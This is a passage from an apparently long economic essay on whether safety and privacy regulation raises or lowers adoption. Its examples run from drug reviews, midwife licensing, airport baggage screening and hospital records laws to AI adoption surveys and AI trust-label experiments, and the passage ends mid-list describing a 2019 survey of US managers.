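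Measuring the effect would require total prescriptions for each type of illness. Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a month for some complaint, 300 of them for drugs that the review removes. If they then write 1,000 for the remaining drugs, patients have only switched. If they write 1,100, the review may have brought in new patients. If they write 850, half of the patients on the withdrawn drugs have stopped taking anything. Their health may be no worse, because those drugs didn't work, and may even be better without the side effects, so the fall in consumption could be a sign of success.

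Confidence could also have fallen, because news that doctors had been prescribing useless drugs for years might have made patients doubt the remaining ones, much as fraud cases drove American households out of shares. Rising prescriptions alone wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because better medicines were arriving and Medicaid had begun paying for poor patients' prescriptions. Comparing illnesses that lost many drugs with those that lost few would account for Medicaid better than for new medicines, which didn't arrive evenly across illnesses.

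### Licences for midwives and doctors

Licensing tests the person who provides a service. It can reassure customers, but it also limits how many people may do the work. Both effects raise the price, so only the change in the quantity sold shows which is larger. The economist A. Frank Adams and colleagues used this reasoning in *Occupational Licensing of a Credence Good* (2003) to study American nurse-midwives, who are registered nurses with extra training and certification from their professional college.

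All states allowed nurse-midwives to practise, but their rules differed. By the mid-1990s, 24 states and the District of Columbia let them prescribe drugs freely within their field, 16 limited this power or put it under a doctor's control, and 10 refused it. States also differed on whether doctors had to supervise them, and on their access to hospitals and insurance payments. Adams and colleagues found that regulation both raised demand for nurse-midwives and restricted their supply, and that the effect on supply was larger. Moving from average rules to the lightest ones would have raised nurse-midwives' share of births from just under 6 percent to a little over 11 percent. With about 3.9 million births a year, they would have attended roughly 200,000 more.

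These rules fail Carpenter's test. But hardly any of the lost customers left the market, since a woman who can't find a midwife will usually give birth with an obstetrician. The rules mainly shifted births from midwives to obstetricians, whose profession had lobbied for them. Doctors had nearly driven midwives out of existence in the early twentieth century.

The result is also narrow because nurse-midwives already had a professional certificate in every state, so additional rules could add little trust. Even the lightest rules regulated the market by putting midwives on a par with obstetricians, which could mean guaranteeing them hospital access or making insurers pay them. Midwives may also have had more political support for looser rules in states where many women wanted midwives, so some of the difference between states could reflect the effect of use on regulation.

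Midwives' share of births rose from 0.9 percent in 1975 to almost 6 percent in 1995 despite the restrictions, as women demanded more choice and hospital births became more expensive. As evidence that lighter rules are safe, Adams and colleagues mention that midwives attended three quarters of births in Europe, where fewer mothers and babies reportedly died. But European countries also differ from the US in income support and access to health care, so the comparison doesn't show whether American women would have been as safe under lighter rules.

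Licensing may raise customers' confidence more when they have no other way to judge a seller. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by Law and Marks on early American licensing laws, which found that a licence could help minority workers in occupations where they were under-represented and customers found quality hard to judge. The licence gave customers proof of competence, so they had less reason to rely on prejudice. This fits the prediction that unknown sellers gain most from official approval, though it concerns who got the work rather than the total amount of work.

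Total use of physicians provides almost no evidence about whether licensing increased demand, because medicine improved over the same period. Doctors in 1950 could prescribe penicillin, which was not available in 1900, so patients had good reason to see doctors more often whether or not licensing had made them more trusting.

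## Airport screening and health records: when users and firms bear the cost

Economists have directly measured adoption after protective rules in air travel and hospital software, using the US government's sample of airline tickets and an industry database of when American hospitals installed their software. Both rules imposed obvious burdens, since luggage screening took up passengers' time and medical privacy laws made it harder for hospitals to share records. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of how much milk families bought before and after city inspections began.

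### Screening bags after September 2001

In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, President Bush signed a law that replaced private contractors with federal employees at the checkpoints for passengers and hand luggage. It also required airports to screen every checked bag for explosives, up from about 5 percent before the attacks. Congress wanted to restore confidence in flying as well as make it safer, and passengers could see both changes, so greater trust should have raised demand. But at most airports passengers now had to spend time taking their bags to a separate screening area.

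Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, estimated the net effect of baggage screening on passenger numbers using a government sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003. Of the 50 busiest airports, 17 began screening bags between 10 September and 29 October 2002, and the other 33 began before 1 January 2003, most of them probably in the last days of December. The researchers compared the change in passengers at airports that had started screening with the change at airports that had not, for each airline on each direct route.

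The table shows their main estimates as approximate percentage changes. An asterisk marks those that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Passengers | Baggage screening, all airports | Baggage screening, 50 busiest | Federal checkpoint staff, all airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trip at the airport | −6.3* | −9.5* | −0.4 |
| Changing planes there | +4.6 | +3.8 | −0.2 |
| Starting the journey home | −2.6 | −3.7 | −1.1 |
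| Starting a trip of under 500 miles | −11.6* | −15.7* | −3.5 |

Passengers who change planes don't go through security again, so they serve as a second comparison group. A closed runway or bad weather should have reduced the number of connecting passengers too, but that number didn't fall. The regression removes the effects of anything that hit every airport in the same quarter, including the nationwide fear of flying and the new federal security charge, which applied everywhere from the same date. Neither fares nor the number of flights changed when baggage screening began, so passengers weren't reacting to higher prices or fewer flights.

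The larger loss on short trips also points to inconvenience, because people can drive 300 miles more easily than 2,000. Blalock and colleagues estimate that this switch to driving caused about 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002, and that airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue. Both figures apply the 6 percent loss to every airport for the whole quarter, although most of the busiest airports had barely started screening by the end of it. The figures better represent the effects of a full quarter of bag screening at every airport.

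### Could reassurance be hiding in the estimate?

People who felt safer because the government was now checking luggage probably learned about the checks from national news. That would have raised demand at every airport at about the same time, and the regression removes national changes in both confidence and fear. The 6 percent figure therefore measures what happened when screening reached a passenger's own airport. It can't show how many people would have flown if Congress had never passed the law.

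The change in the number of connecting passengers gives a hint of whether the new screening reassured people enough to fly more. These passengers flew on the same planes as the newly screened bags, so they got some of the extra safety without the extra queue. Their numbers rose by 4.6 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 4 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. Some of them had also been through the new screening at the airport where they started, which would lower the estimate. The data are consistent with a reassurance effect of a few percent or with no effect.

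Blalock and colleagues checked whether delay could explain a loss of this size. They put the cost of a typical one-way trip at $330, made up of a $180 fare and six hours of travel at $25 an hour. Half an hour of screening adds $12.50, or 3.8 percent. If a 1 percent rise in cost cuts travel by 1.6 percent, the lowest of the published estimates they considered, demand falls by about 6 percent, very close to the drop they measured.

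Those published estimates describe how travellers respond to *fares*, however, and $12.50 is 7 percent of a $180 fare. On that basis, half an hour of delay should have cut travel by about 11 percent. In the earlier notation, a 6.3 percent fall means that c exceeded v by about $7. Either a 17-minute delay with no reassurance or a 30-minute delay with reassurance worth about $5.40 a trip would produce that gap. Nobody measured the delay, so the study can't separate its effect from that of reassurance. It does show that any reassurance from local screening was worth less to passengers than the trouble.

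The fall in trips could also reflect greater fear of flying among people who lived near the September 11 attacks, but the checkpoint results count against this explanation. The airports that screened bags early include Boston and Newark, where three of the four hijacked flights took off, as well as LaGuardia, Kennedy and Washington National. If people near the attacks were slower to start flying again, trips starting at those airports would have fallen while connecting traffic held up, as the table shows. But federal staff also took over checkpoints early at Boston, Newark, LaGuardia and Kennedy, and the results show no similar loss from that change.

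The loss in demand may have been temporary. Every airport had to screen bags by the start of 2003, which left no comparison group after that. Blalock and colleagues expected demand to recover as airports improved their equipment. If passengers at the first airports were already getting used to screening, the regression overstates the average effect, because it uses those airports as a comparison for the later ones. If the loss persisted at 6 percent, it would account for most of the 7.4 percent drop in demand that Ito and Lee still found in late 2003.

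The switch from private to federal checkpoint screeners comes closer to testing the effect of reassurance alone. The new screeners had more than 100 hours of training, against about 12 for X-ray operators at the private firms, and there were many more of them. In an April 2004 poll, 59 percent of respondents said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones. Passenger numbers hardly changed, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of 4 percent. Fares rose by about 2 percent, which could be a faint sign of higher demand. People may have felt safer without seeing that as a reason to fly more.

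### Medical privacy laws and hospital software

Hospitals decide whether to replace paper files with electronic medical records, and patients mostly have to accept the decision. Only 41 percent of US hospitals had a basic system by 2005, some thirty years after the first ones appeared. Patients had reason to worry. Someone offered the confidential records of nearly 200,000 patients of a Californian medical group for sale on Craigslist, a classified advertising site. In a February 2005 poll, 70 percent of people expressed concern about the privacy of electronic records, and respondents split almost evenly on whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

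By 2002 about half the states had laws that stopped hospitals from disclosing a patient's information without permission. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that these laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent. A Health Imaging news report on the study, *Management Science*, gives the reduction as 11 percent in each three-year period, or 24 percent overall. The laws might have had the opposite effect, because hospitals could tell patients that the law protected them.

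The main reason seems to be that a computerised record is worth more when other hospitals can read it. Suppose a system costs a hospital $10 million and saves it $9 million on its own paperwork, and each neighbouring hospital with a compatible system adds $0.4 million in benefits through electronic file exchange. With three such neighbours, the benefits come to $10.2 million and the hospital buys the system. If a privacy law makes exchanging files so laborious that each neighbour adds only $0.1 million, the benefits fall to $9.3 million and the hospital stays with paper. The next hospital then has one fewer neighbour to exchange files with, so a modest compliance cost can discourage adoption across a whole region.

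An earlier draft of the same paper, Miller and Tucker (2008), found that in states without the laws, one hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbour would adopt by about 7 percent. It found no detectable effect in states with them. The laws also changed which software hospitals bought. Hospitals were generally more likely to choose a system that could exchange data if their neighbours already had one, but this effect was 32 percent weaker where a privacy law applied. Among hospitals using Meditech, a large supplier whose systems worked well with each other but were expensive to connect to other suppliers' systems, the effect was 67 percent weaker.

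Compliance also costs money within a single hospital. Tucker said in Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records* that if state law lets only certain staff see certain records, a hospital may have to build filters and access controls, and that this work discourages hospitals from adopting electronic records.

### Laws that states chose to pass, or to drop

States with privacy laws were larger and richer than the others, so a simple comparison could mislead in either direction. The published study follows the same hospitals from 1996 to 2005, which removes any permanent differences between them, and adjusts for national trends. It therefore tests whether adoption changed when state law did. The draft counts 19 changes in state law over this period, 15 of which weakened privacy protection, so much of the evidence concerns what happens when a state removes a safety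 rule. The University of Virginia (2009), where Miller teaches, reported that adoption rose by 21 percent in states that dropped their extra rules and by 11 percent over the same years in states that kept them.

Causation may also run the other way. If hospitals in a state were about to buy new systems and lobbied to remove a law that hindered them, adoption would have risen there anyway. Economists address this problem with an instrument, something that makes a state more likely to have the law but has no other connection with hospital software. The draft used the share of residents who had signed up to the national list that blocks telemarketing calls, and each state's resistance to federal identity-card rules. The published version used the state's political representation.

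Miller and Tucker's own starting point suggests an objection to the draft's instruments. People who hate telemarketers may also dislike having their medical files on a network, and hospitals might hold back on electronic records for that reason even in a state with no privacy law. The draft's results also depend heavily on the instruments. Without them, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly *more* likely to have electronic records. With them, the effect became a fall of 27 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level.

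The published result is better supported, because the fall in adoption appears both when hospitals are followed over time and when a different instrument is used. *Privacy of Digital Health Information* (Miller 2024), a review of the research, reports that a later study by Miller and Tucker reached the same result. They also ran a placebo test on software for monitoring intensive care patients, because hospitals almost never share the data it collects with one another. Privacy laws had no clear effect on adoption of this software, as the data-exchange explanation predicts, but the estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

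Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, objected that the data were old. This matters most for the comparison group, because a federal privacy rule covered hospitals in every state from 2003. By the end of the period, the study was comparing strict protection with basic protection, which may already have given patients most of the reassurance they wanted. The result fits the argument that stronger privacy rules do not raise internet use, and it has the same gap, because nobody measured whether patients in the stricter states trusted their hospitals more. Miller says the laws may well have reassured some patients, but the effect was small next to the cost to hospitals.

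Delay also harmed patients. In further work that Miller describes, a 10 percent increase in basic electronic records in a county was associated with 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 births.

### Did money or consent build the exchanges?

A health information exchange is an organisation that lets separate hospitals and clinics share patients' records. Many US states passed laws to encourage these exchanges, usually with funding, to protect the privacy of the records, or to do both. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, found that privacy rules without incentives could reduce the number of exchanges in planning or operation. Only states that combined incentives with a requirement for patient consent saw a net increase in working exchanges.

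*Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons 2016), an account from Carnegie Mellon University, describes data covering local health care markets every six months from 2004 to 2009. Incentives combined with consent rules raised the likelihood that a market had a working exchange by 11 percent, while incentives alone brought no measurable gain.

Money alone did roughly nothing and consent rules alone did harm, but the two together helped, so each changed the effect of the other. The money may have paid for the software and staff that a consent rule requires, and the rule may have reduced objections that would otherwise have stalled a funded project. Adjerid and colleagues have some direct evidence for the second explanation, since exchanges in states with both reported less trouble from patients' privacy concerns than exchanges elsewhere. Those reports came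 from the organisations running the exchanges, not from patients.

The states also chose their own laws. A state whose legislature could get hospitals, insurers and privacy campaigners to agree on one bill with funding probably had a health sector that was already cooperating, and might have built exchanges under almost any law. The comparison does not show that the subsidies were equally generous. Only about half the states had passed any law of this kind by 2016, so a limited number of states had each combination of incentives and privacy rules.

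Other evidence suggests a larger role for money. Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange*, conclude that when hospitals and doctors complain about legal obstacles, their real worries are probably economic, and that cheaper exchange or larger payments may do more to increase participation than loosening the law further. Miller's review describes an economic motive for withholding data. Hospitals in large chains shared less data with outsiders than other hospitals did, despite having better technology, apparently because patients are less likely to leave if their records stay within the chain.

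A consent rule could help get a health information exchange approved and then keep most people's records out of it. *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* reports that keeping consent procedures to a minimum appeared to increase the volume of records exchanged substantially. Japan has spent public money on more than 400 exchanges since the 2000s, but registered patients make up only 1 percent of the population, according to *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan*. The study names the way patients give consent as one possible cause. Counting exchanges, as Adjerid and colleagues did, would capture a consent rule's help with approval but not its effect on how many records are shared.

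Consent may not protect people much either. In experiments for his dissertation, *Uninformed Consent*, Adjerid (2018) found that small changes to the wording and framing of privacy notices and settings could manipulate what people agreed to. He suggests that privacy risks could persist or even grow while adoption rises. American deposit insurance before 1920 similarly drew in customers without making the banks safer.

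### Notice, control and limits on use

Genetic testing, where the patient usually decides, gives the clearest comparison between types of privacy rule. Miller and Tucker studied more than 80,000 Americans surveyed in 2000, 2005 and 2010, of whom fewer than 1 percent had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* reports that state laws giving patients control over whether their results were passed on increased testing, while laws requiring a warning about privacy risks reduced it. Laws that banned employers or insurers from discriminating on the results had no detectable effect, perhaps because patients doubted they could prove discrimination.

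Much of the fall in testing under the warning laws came from hospitals, which became less likely to offer the test. The warnings may also have made patients think more about privacy. That would count against the idea that regulation grows markets by building trust, since an honest warning can lower trust in a product that is no riskier than before.

Miller's review includes two more rules that raised use by giving people control. One let people remove identifying details from the state's register of COVID-19 vaccinations, and vaccination rates rose. The other capped what a clinic or hospital could charge patients for copies of their paper records, which led more hospitals to adopt electronic ones. The cap could have had this effect without increasing trust, because it gave hospitals a reason to lower the cost of copying.

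### The GDPR and what people do online

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law of 2018, contains rules of both kinds. It requires firms to tell people how they use personal data, and often to ask first, and it gives people rights to see their data, erase it and take it elsewhere. The health studies suggest that some of these provisions could increase use and others reduce it, so a single figure for the law's effect could average opposing effects.

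The fall in start-ups in Yun's review is a loss on the supply side and doesn't show that people went online less. In the same review, EU residents browsed more after the law, but even if the law caused the whole increase, that would not show greater trust. People may browse more because the web got worse, for example if they now have to visit five online shops to find a pair of shoes instead of four.

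Website records can mislead in the other direction, because many sites count visitors with the same tracking files that the law lets people refuse. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 visitors a day before and after the law, and 1,500 of them start refusing the files. The shop's records will show a 15 percent fall, although nobody has left. Sales are a better guide, provided the shop counts them from payment records and not with the tracking software.

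The GDPR took effect across the EU on a single day, so researchers can't compare early- and late-adopting member states, as they could for the stock market directives. People outside the EU are an imperfect comparison group, because some global firms changed their practices for everyone. Browsing data also omit any use lost because a start-up never launched its service, just as prescription records omit the drugs that companies never introduced after 1962.

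## Whether distrust is what holds AI use back

Some argue that regulation will increase the use of AI, much as others claim that privacy laws increase internet use. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission called for an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the legal certainty to innovate with it. *Mission critical* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, called regulation in fields such as medicine, transport and food "an enabler of innovation". Parker, who works at the institute, wrote in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that making AI safe before sale is "a faster route to promote public confidence in adoption". Charlton, an Australian minister, said in *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation* that making AI safe and getting everyone to use it are "not a trade-off".

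The Ada Lovelace Institute's examples are mostly the stated aims of British regulators, such as the Food Standards Agency's mission of "Food you can trust". A regulator can aim for public trust without increasing sales. Aviation is another favourite model. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* recommends licences, checklists and confidential reporting of mistakes, so that the AI industry can "flourish safely". It concedes that many of aviation's safety measures "arrived as responses to catastrophic accidents", so people were already flying when those measures came in.

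Some critics doubt that stricter rules add any trust, as McQuinn and Castro did about privacy laws. Others blame the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for Europe's lag behind the US. According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, they believe the Act "has spooked boards and tied up legal departments". The writer sees some truth in this but thinks scarce capital and skills matter more.

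### Four premises

The argument that safety rules speed up the use of AI needs four premises.

1. Many people and firms hold back from AI that they could be using.
2. Distrust is one of their main reasons.
3. Safety rules would make them trust AI more.
4. The extra use that this trust brings would exceed the use lost to compliance costs.

Premise 3 also requires people to hear about the rules and to believe that the regulator enforces them.

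If premise 2 or 3 is false, a rule can still raise use through the permission channel. A hospital may trust an AI system but wait to use it until the law is clear. The Commission promised both confidence and legal certainty in its white paper, but evidence for one does not support the other.

### Low trust and heavy use

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. Yet in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast. People can hold that opinion and still use a chatbot every day, because the opinion is about AI's effect on society, not whether a chatbot can help them write a letter.

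Australians are among the people who trust AI least. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 50 percent of Australians used AI regularly but only 36 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 14 percent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and Australians were the least likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* describes a later survey by the country's privacy regulator, in which 4 percent of respondents said they trusted AI companies and 3 percent said they trusted social media, though most Australians use it.

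Mass use shows that distrust doesn't stop most of these people from starting to use AI, but they might use it more if they trusted it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may refuse to ask it about chest pain, and surveys that only count users don't measure that difference.

Some distrust is also about things a safety rule wouldn't change. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that two thirds of Europeans agree that AI and robots steal people's jobs, while more than 70 percent think they improve productivity at work. Knowing that an AI is accurate will not do much to reassure a worker who fears losing a job to it.

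### Why people who don't use AI say they don't

In 2025, 32.7 percent of people in the EU had used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code on request) in the previous three months. The share was 64 percent among people aged 16 to 24 and 7 percent among those aged 65 to 74. Around 40 percent of the youngest group used it for their studies, and about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 used it for work. Many older people may therefore have fewer occasions to use it.

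Few non-users gave reasons that suggest distrust. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 64 percent of them said they had no need for these tools, 14 percent were unsure how to use them, 9 percent didn't know about them, and 7 percent had concerns about privacy or security. Non-users were about 67 percent of the population, so those with privacy or security concerns made up less than 5 percent of it. If a law had removed those concerns and all of these people had started using AI, use would have risen from about 33 to about 37 percent.

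Distrust looks much more important in figures from INE, Spain's statistics office. Among non-users, 44 percent mentioned privacy, security or data protection, about the same share as said they didn't know how to use the tools, and 67 percent said they had no need for them. But the Spanish percentages add up to more than 200, so people could give several reasons, while Eurostat's add up to 94. At least 11 percent of Spanish non-users cited both privacy and lack of need, and a privacy law alone would probably not have won them over.

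Some people may answer "no need" because they think chatbots make things up. These surveys therefore give a rough idea of how many people avoid AI because of privacy worries, but probably understate how many avoid it because they doubt its accuracy. For ordinary consumers, premise 2 looks weak but not refuted.

### What firms say

Firms are further behind, although how far depends on the definition of use. According to data.europa.eu, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, found that about 70 percent of firms in a December 2025 survey used AI to some degree, including those only experimenting, but just 7 percent called their use significant. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) attributes such differences to how researchers define adoption and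 how and when they ask about it. National figures have also been changing quickly. For Germany, Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) gives 37 percent for all firms with at least ten workers and 73 percent for large ones.

The table lists the reasons firms gave. The first column covers euro-area firms that used AI moderately, rarely or not at all. The second covers EU firms with at least ten workers that had considered AI but didn't use it. Its figures are Eurostat data from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. Only 11.1 percent of EU firms were in this second group, so the third column restates its answers as shares of all firms.

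| Reason | Euro-area firms, December 2025 | EU firms that considered AI, 2025 | All EU firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or expertise | 25% | 70% | 7.8% |
| Privacy and data protection (with ethics in the first column) | 19% | 53% | 5.9% |
| Unclear legal consequences | – | 54% | 6.0% |
| Incompatible systems | 19% | – | – |
| Not useful | 16% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Distrust of AI's results | 13% | – | – |
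| Cost exceeds benefit | 9% | – | – |

Lack of skills is the top reason in both surveys. Distrust of results ranks fifth of the six reasons in the euro-area survey. A significant minority of respondents cite it, but it is hard to call it a main reason.

About 20 percent of EU firms already used AI, and 11 percent had considered it and held back. The remaining 69 percent or so had never considered it, and nobody asked them why. If a new law settled every legal question and every firm citing legal uncertainty then adopted AI, use would rise from 20 percent to about 26 percent. That would be a large gain, but at least 24 percent of the firms that had considered AI and held back cited both missing expertise and legal uncertainty, and a new law wouldn't give them the staff they lack.

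In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) infers from the same Eurostat data that most firms recognise AI's value, because only about 2 percent of medium and large firms call it useless. That inference goes too far, since firms that had never thought about AI could not give that answer. The euro-area survey included those firms, and in it 23 percent of firms with fewer than ten workers said AI wasn't useful to them, compared with 8 percent of large firms.

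Firms may also report more barriers as they use AI more. Markeviciute reports that medium-sized firms in Denmark, Germany and Finland were the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, although Denmark and Finland usually lead Europe in AI adoption. Presumably more firms there have got far enough with AI to discover what expertise they lack. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern for distrust. Firms in information technology and research were the most likely of any sector to use AI significantly, but they were also the most likely to distrust its results (23 percent) and to have concerns about data, privacy or ethics (26 percent). The sector has adopted AI despite this distrust, though distrust may keep its firms from relying on AI more heavily.

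The privacy answers are especially easy to misread. Eurostat asked firms about concerns over *violating* data protection and privacy. Some firms that gave this reason were probably afraid of breaking the law, so an existing rule was part of what held them back. A stricter privacy rule could increase this compliance cost. A shortage of skilled staff could also make any new AI rule more expensive to comply with, because firms often already can't find the people who would carry out the required checks.

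Ferrando and colleagues also describe a randomised trial on firms. About 80 percent of the firms underestimated how many competitors had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. When researchers told firms the true figures, the firms' planned rates of AI investment rose by nearly 2 points, so ignorance about rivals was part of what had held them back. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial in which researchers tell firms about a safety law.

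### People who say that rules would change their minds

The most direct support for premise 3 comes from surveys. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,300 Australians by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an independent think tank in Canberra, in which 70 percent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Only 1 percent trusted AI completely, and 44 percent had little or no trust that people would use it responsibly. According to the institute's podcast, Tech Mirror, its researchers classed 45 percent of Australians as open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards and 15 percent as "entrenched sceptics", which leaves 40 percent in two more enthusiastic groups.

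But half of Australians were already using AI regularly in the KPMG study more than a year earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, at least a tenth of Australians were regular users who were also in the sceptical or waiting groups. The questions differed, so this is only a rough check, but some people who say they are waiting for safeguards apparently already use AI.

Parker reports that 72 percent of people in Britain said in 2024 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2022–23. People who are more comfortable with AI won't necessarily use it more. In a further poll of 1,928 British adults in late 2025, 89 percent agreed that nobody should roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". These respondents were willing to accept slower adoption in return for safety.

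The same poll found that 84 percent of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, which raises a difficulty for premise 3. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, official approval raises confidence only if buyers don't think the regulator is colluding with the firm. A government that passed a weak law might therefore win little trust, even among people who had asked for a law.

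Stated intentions are weak evidence. The Australian question didn't mention any price, delay or missing feature. Each respondent could imagine whatever "strong rules" they would find most reassuring, although no actual law could satisfy all of them. People may also say yes because they favour regulation in general. And someone who expects to use AI more next year anyway can truthfully say they would use it more under strong rules, even if the rules make no difference.

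Polls about the Boeing 737 MAX and federal airport screeners were poor predictors of how many people would fly. The 70 percent in Australia is best read as a measure of public support for rules.

### Labels on invented AI systems

Experiments can improve on polls by showing the effect of a particular assurance. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine using an AI system and randomly chose who would see a label certifying it as trustworthy. Participants rated how competent they thought the system was and how much they intended to use such systems, each on a seven-point scale.

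The volunteers in the first two experiments were recruited through social media and messages, and most lived in Germany. They imagined applying for a job with a company whose AI system, MyJob, decides whom to interview. The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to match the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Some judged systems for hiring or university admission, and others judged systems that recommend music or television series.

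| Experiment | People | What participants rated | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | System with a simple label | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232 | System with a simple label | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Second | 232 | System with a label listing seven principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| Third | 846 | System with a label listing seven principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Third | 846 | Unlabelled system, after or before a labelled one | −0.29 | −0.29 |

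The figures are points gained or lost compared with people who saw no label. Because people were randomly assigned to see a label or not, the labels clearly caused the higher ratings. The size of the effect is unclear. The simple label raised intended use twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario was the same. The label with seven principles raised intentions only about a quarter as much in the British sample as in the second experiment. The British estimate is the most useful because its sample was larger and more representative. In that sample, the label raised the average intention from 3.40 to 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

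Even that may be too high, because everyone in the third experiment read that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and people who saw an unlabelled system read that it had not received one. Without labels, nobody would have had this reason to rate a system lower.

The last row of the table suggests that labels divert use from unlabelled systems. People who had rated one labelled system were less willing to use a different, unlabelled one than people who had seen no labels. The labelled system gained 0.64 points and the unlabelled one lost 0.29, so intended use rose on balance across the pair. If each labelled system competed with three unlabelled ones and each of those lost 0.29 points, the losses would total 0.87 points, more than the gain. De Almeida and colleagues point out that slow or biased certification would make this problem worse, since some trustworthy systems would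 go without a label. A law requiring every system to meet the standard would remove the contrast between labelled and unlabelled systems, but the experiments didn't test a label that every product carries.

The ratings also don't test the effect of a public rule, because participants read that a foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. If the ratings carry over to real products, private assurance could produce much of the same gain as a public rule. A job applicant also doesn't choose whether an employer uses MyJob, so the applicant's willingness to use it may have little influence on whether it spreads.

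The label's effect was about as large for music recommendations as for hiring. This is odd if labels work by reducing fear of harm, since a bad music recommendation does almost no harm. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as a general sign of credibility. If so, a label could raise trust whether or not the system deserved it, much as early deposit insurance drew savers to banks that were becoming riskier.

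A graded label can lower trust as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a green, yellow or red light for high, intermediate or low trustworthiness. Trust, intended use and the price people would pay all rose with the grade. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. On this evidence, grading would raise the total use of AI only if enough products earned green lights to make up for the red ones. Pfeuffer favours compulsory labels because they would help people trust the right products.

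Pfeuffer also found that the labels had the largest effects on people who already trusted AI and rated their own knowledge of it highly. This suggests that rules may do little to win over distrustful people. Christensen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for European share ownership, which increased most where people trusted one another least. Pfeuffer's result was exploratory, though, and people who distrusted AI may have rated the products so low to begin with that a red light could hardly push their ratings lower.

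### Chatbots and high-stakes uses

The case for rules is weakest for everyday chatbots. Many are free to try, and users can see whether a drafted email reads well, so they can build up trust through experience. It is harder to judge medical advice or the reasons a hiring system rejected someone. Like canned meat in 1900, an AI doctor is a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after using it, so a rule could give them confidence that experience can't. The label experiments found no larger effect in high-stakes cases (hiring and university admission) than in entertainment, but they included no medical system.

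In high-stakes work, there is better evidence that unclear rules and liability hold back AI use than that public distrust does. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, in which a large majority of British family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. Parker adds that many police forces have lacked the confidence to use newer technology for identifying people without a clear legal framework. The air traffic controllers at NATS gave the same reason for delay. Parker also reports that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from company policies, and the early airlines had similar trouble getting insurance. In each case the professional or the firm needs to know who is liable if something goes wrong, while the patient or passenger may never learn that a rule exists.

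These reports come from people who want rules, and the institute quoting them campaigns for rules. But they are consistent with Berger and colleagues' finding that prescriptions rose after regulators approved a drug for a new use. Doctors may likewise use AI more once it is approved.

The effect of safety rules depends on the use, as driving shows. Driver aids such as automatic braking spread without a mandate, but a driverless taxi in California needs state permits before it can carry paying passengers, no matter how much they trust it. Safety rules could therefore do little for sales of driver aids but still determine whether a driverless taxi service can operate.

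## What AI rules have done to adoption so far

Polls about AI rules mostly ask the public. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, asked the people who decide whether a company uses AI. In August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, they surveyed 1,245 US managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read a short paragraph about the growth of AI. A randomly chosen fifth then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety and privacy. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

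- General AI law: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before Congress that would make companies report on how their AI systems work and what harm they might do.
- Industry regulator: the approach of the agency for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration's plan to approve medical AI before sale.
- Existing law: the rules on negligence, employment and civil rights that already applied to AI.
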